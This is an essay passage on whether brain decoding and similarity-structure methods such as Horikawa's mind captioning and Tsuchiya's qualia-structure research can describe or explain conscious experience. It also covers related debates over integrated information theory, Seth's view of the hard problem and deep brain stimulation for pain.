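Researchers don't need to ask for ratings if they already know what the person is looking at. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people in Japan for about 17 hours each while they watched, and later recalled, short silent videos. He kept 72 of the 2,180 videos out of the fitting to test the decoder.

Online workers had written 20 captions for each video. Horikawa used a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to turn each caption into a long list of numbers, so that captions with similar meanings got similar lists. He then fitted a formula, much like the one for pain, that predicted these numbers from brain activity. To describe a new video, he calculated the numbers from the scan. A second program then suggested words to replace a meaningless placeholder, and the computer kept the versions whose numbers were closest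 to those from the scan. After a hundred rounds, this usually produced an intelligible English sentence.

Horikawa tested each sentence by comparing it with the captions of 100 videos, including the right one. The best match was the right video about half the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. Shuffling the words gave worse results, so the sentences captured some of the relations between things as well as the things themselves. He still identified nearly half the videos when he left out the brain areas that handle language. He admits that, because he used ordinary videos from the web, he can't rule out that the method relies on what usually happens. It might, for example, describe a man biting a dog as a dog biting a man.

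To test recall, Horikawa had participants read a short description of a video, close their eyes and replay the scene in their minds. In the best participants, the decoder he had fitted to brain activity from *watching* videos picked the recalled video out of 100 nearly 40 per cent of the time. Reading the description probably doesn't explain this, because in most participants the results were much closer to chance when he decoded activity from the reading period.

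This is an impressive result that goes well beyond telling hot from warm, but it is mostly about what a video shows. Horikawa told the strangers who wrote the captions to describe what was visible and leave out their feelings about it, and his decoded sentences rarely mention feelings either. If one person found a clip touching and another was bored by it, the decoder might well give the same sentence for both. It also might not show whether somebody recalling a scene was picturing it or, like the people who say they have no mental images, just thinking about what happened in it. As a check, he asked participants how well various captions matched what they had seen, and he suggests that training on people's own reports might bring the descriptions closer to their experience. He calls the method an interpretation of mental content, not a literal reconstruction of it.

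We therefore still need people's reports even when we know the stimulus. A decoder fitted only to what was on the screen might correctly identify objects that a person with blindsight denies seeing. To treat its output as a description of an *experience*, we have to assume that the person was aware of what was on the screen, and we normally know this because people tell us.

### Matching patterns of similarity

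Comparing two experiences is much easier than describing one. Most people would struggle to say what orange looks like, but they will readily agree that it is more like red than like blue. The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues have built a research programme on this, which they call "qualia structure". They collect many similarity ratings, look for the overall pattern, and hope to find a matching pattern in the brain.

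*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) used similarity ratings of 93 colours, which make 4,278 possible pairs. Comparing two people's tables of ratings is simple if we assume that my red corresponds to your red. To avoid this assumption, the researchers had a computer match the tables without labels. This is like matching two maps that show the distances between towns but not their names. If the distances are irregular enough, there will be just one good way to lay one map over the other, and we can then check whether each town is matched with itself.

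Neuroscientists can make the same kind of table for a brain by measuring how much its activity differs from one stimulus to another. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025) did this with scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes, and compared the result with a table based on the meanings of the photographs' captions.

A good match between the two tables would be informative despite Newman's objection, because the relations are specific (similarity between experiences and similarity between patterns of activity) and the tables could easily fail to match. A match would also count against some old suggestions that your colours might be mine swapped round, since most ways of swapping them would change the pattern of similarities.

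The match would still be one of structure. In a row of greys from dark to light, neighbours are most alike and the two ends are least alike, and the same is true of a row of tones from soft to loud. A table of similarities among the greys could therefore match one for the tones perfectly, although a pale grey is nothing like a loud noise. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) accept that matching patterns are necessary for two experiences to be the same but do not show that they are.

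Supporters of the programme can answer that the greys and tones match only because we have left out their relations to everything else. A loud noise, for example, makes us jump and is more like a bang than like snow. Tsuchiya and a colleague have appealed to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the relations between them. Roughly, the lemma says that all of an object's relations to the others together determine it completely. I think this shows that enough relations could tell any two human experiences apart. It doesn't show that an experience consists of nothing but its relations, which Russell would deny. A theorem about mathematical objects can't settle whether experiences such as toothaches are like those objects.

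Hendren and colleagues favour a different theory, integrated information theory, according to which the quality of an experience is identical with a structure of causes and effects in whatever produces it. They argue that anyone who starts from physics and looks for matching structures will end up asserting a "brute identity", a claim that two things are one without any reason why. They think they avoid this by starting from what introspection shows about every experience and asking what a physical system would need in order to have the same features. But they too eventually conjecture that the structure of the experience and the structure of causes are identical, so one can ask why a structure of causes should hurt just as easily as why C-fibre firing should.

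### Whether enough prediction would leave nothing to explain

McGinn's remark about staring into a living brain matters less than it seems for finding out *what* its owner is experiencing, because a researcher using a decoder can correctly judge that someone is in pain without seeing anything painful in the scan. But the decoder's weights don't explain why this activity hurts, or why any experience accompanies it at all.

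The British neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Being You* (2021) that researchers should try to explain, predict and control the features of experience. As they succeed, he thinks, the question why there is experience at all, which Chalmers called the hard problem, may dissolve. Seth compares it with the old question about life. Many people once thought that physics and chemistry could never account for living things, but biologists explained heredity, growth and metabolism one after another, and few people now feel that life itself has been left unexplained. Tsuchiya has similar hopes for the study of qualia structure.

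Scientists have begun to use brain signals to control pain as well as predict it. In the 2025 trial *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, researchers found brain signals that predicted each patient's pain, then programmed implants to stimulate the brain in response to those signals. This relieved pain better than sham stimulation did, and the relief lasted up to three and a half years. The trial was small, and Pain News Network's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* reports that two participants had serious complications from surgery.

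However, people can often predict and control something long before they understand it. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked. Seth would fairly reply that he wants much more than a treatment that works. He wants systematic accounts of why particular patterns of brain activity go with particular kinds of experience, and these could well make the link between brain and experience seem less arbitrary.

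Chalmers has argued that the comparison with life is less reassuring than it looks. People mostly wanted to explain what living things do, such as growing, healing and reproducing, and biologists explained how they do it. But Levine's question about pain would remain even after we had explained everything that a person in pain does. Seth can reply that people once felt just as sure that something about life would be left unexplained. They did, but as we saw in the dispute over C-fibres, whether people stay baffled or stop being baffled isn't good evidence either way.

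A better test would be to apply such a theory to a creature that cannot report. Horikawa suggests using his method on infants and animals. If he scanned a bat, though, his decoder would have only human captions to draw on, and could at best indicate that a moth was present. If an account explained why certain activity feels as it does, we should be able to use it to work out whether an octopus with an injured arm is in pain, and what the pain is like. Supporters of integrated information theory say that theirs can guide inferences of this kind, though nobody could check the answer by asking the octopus.
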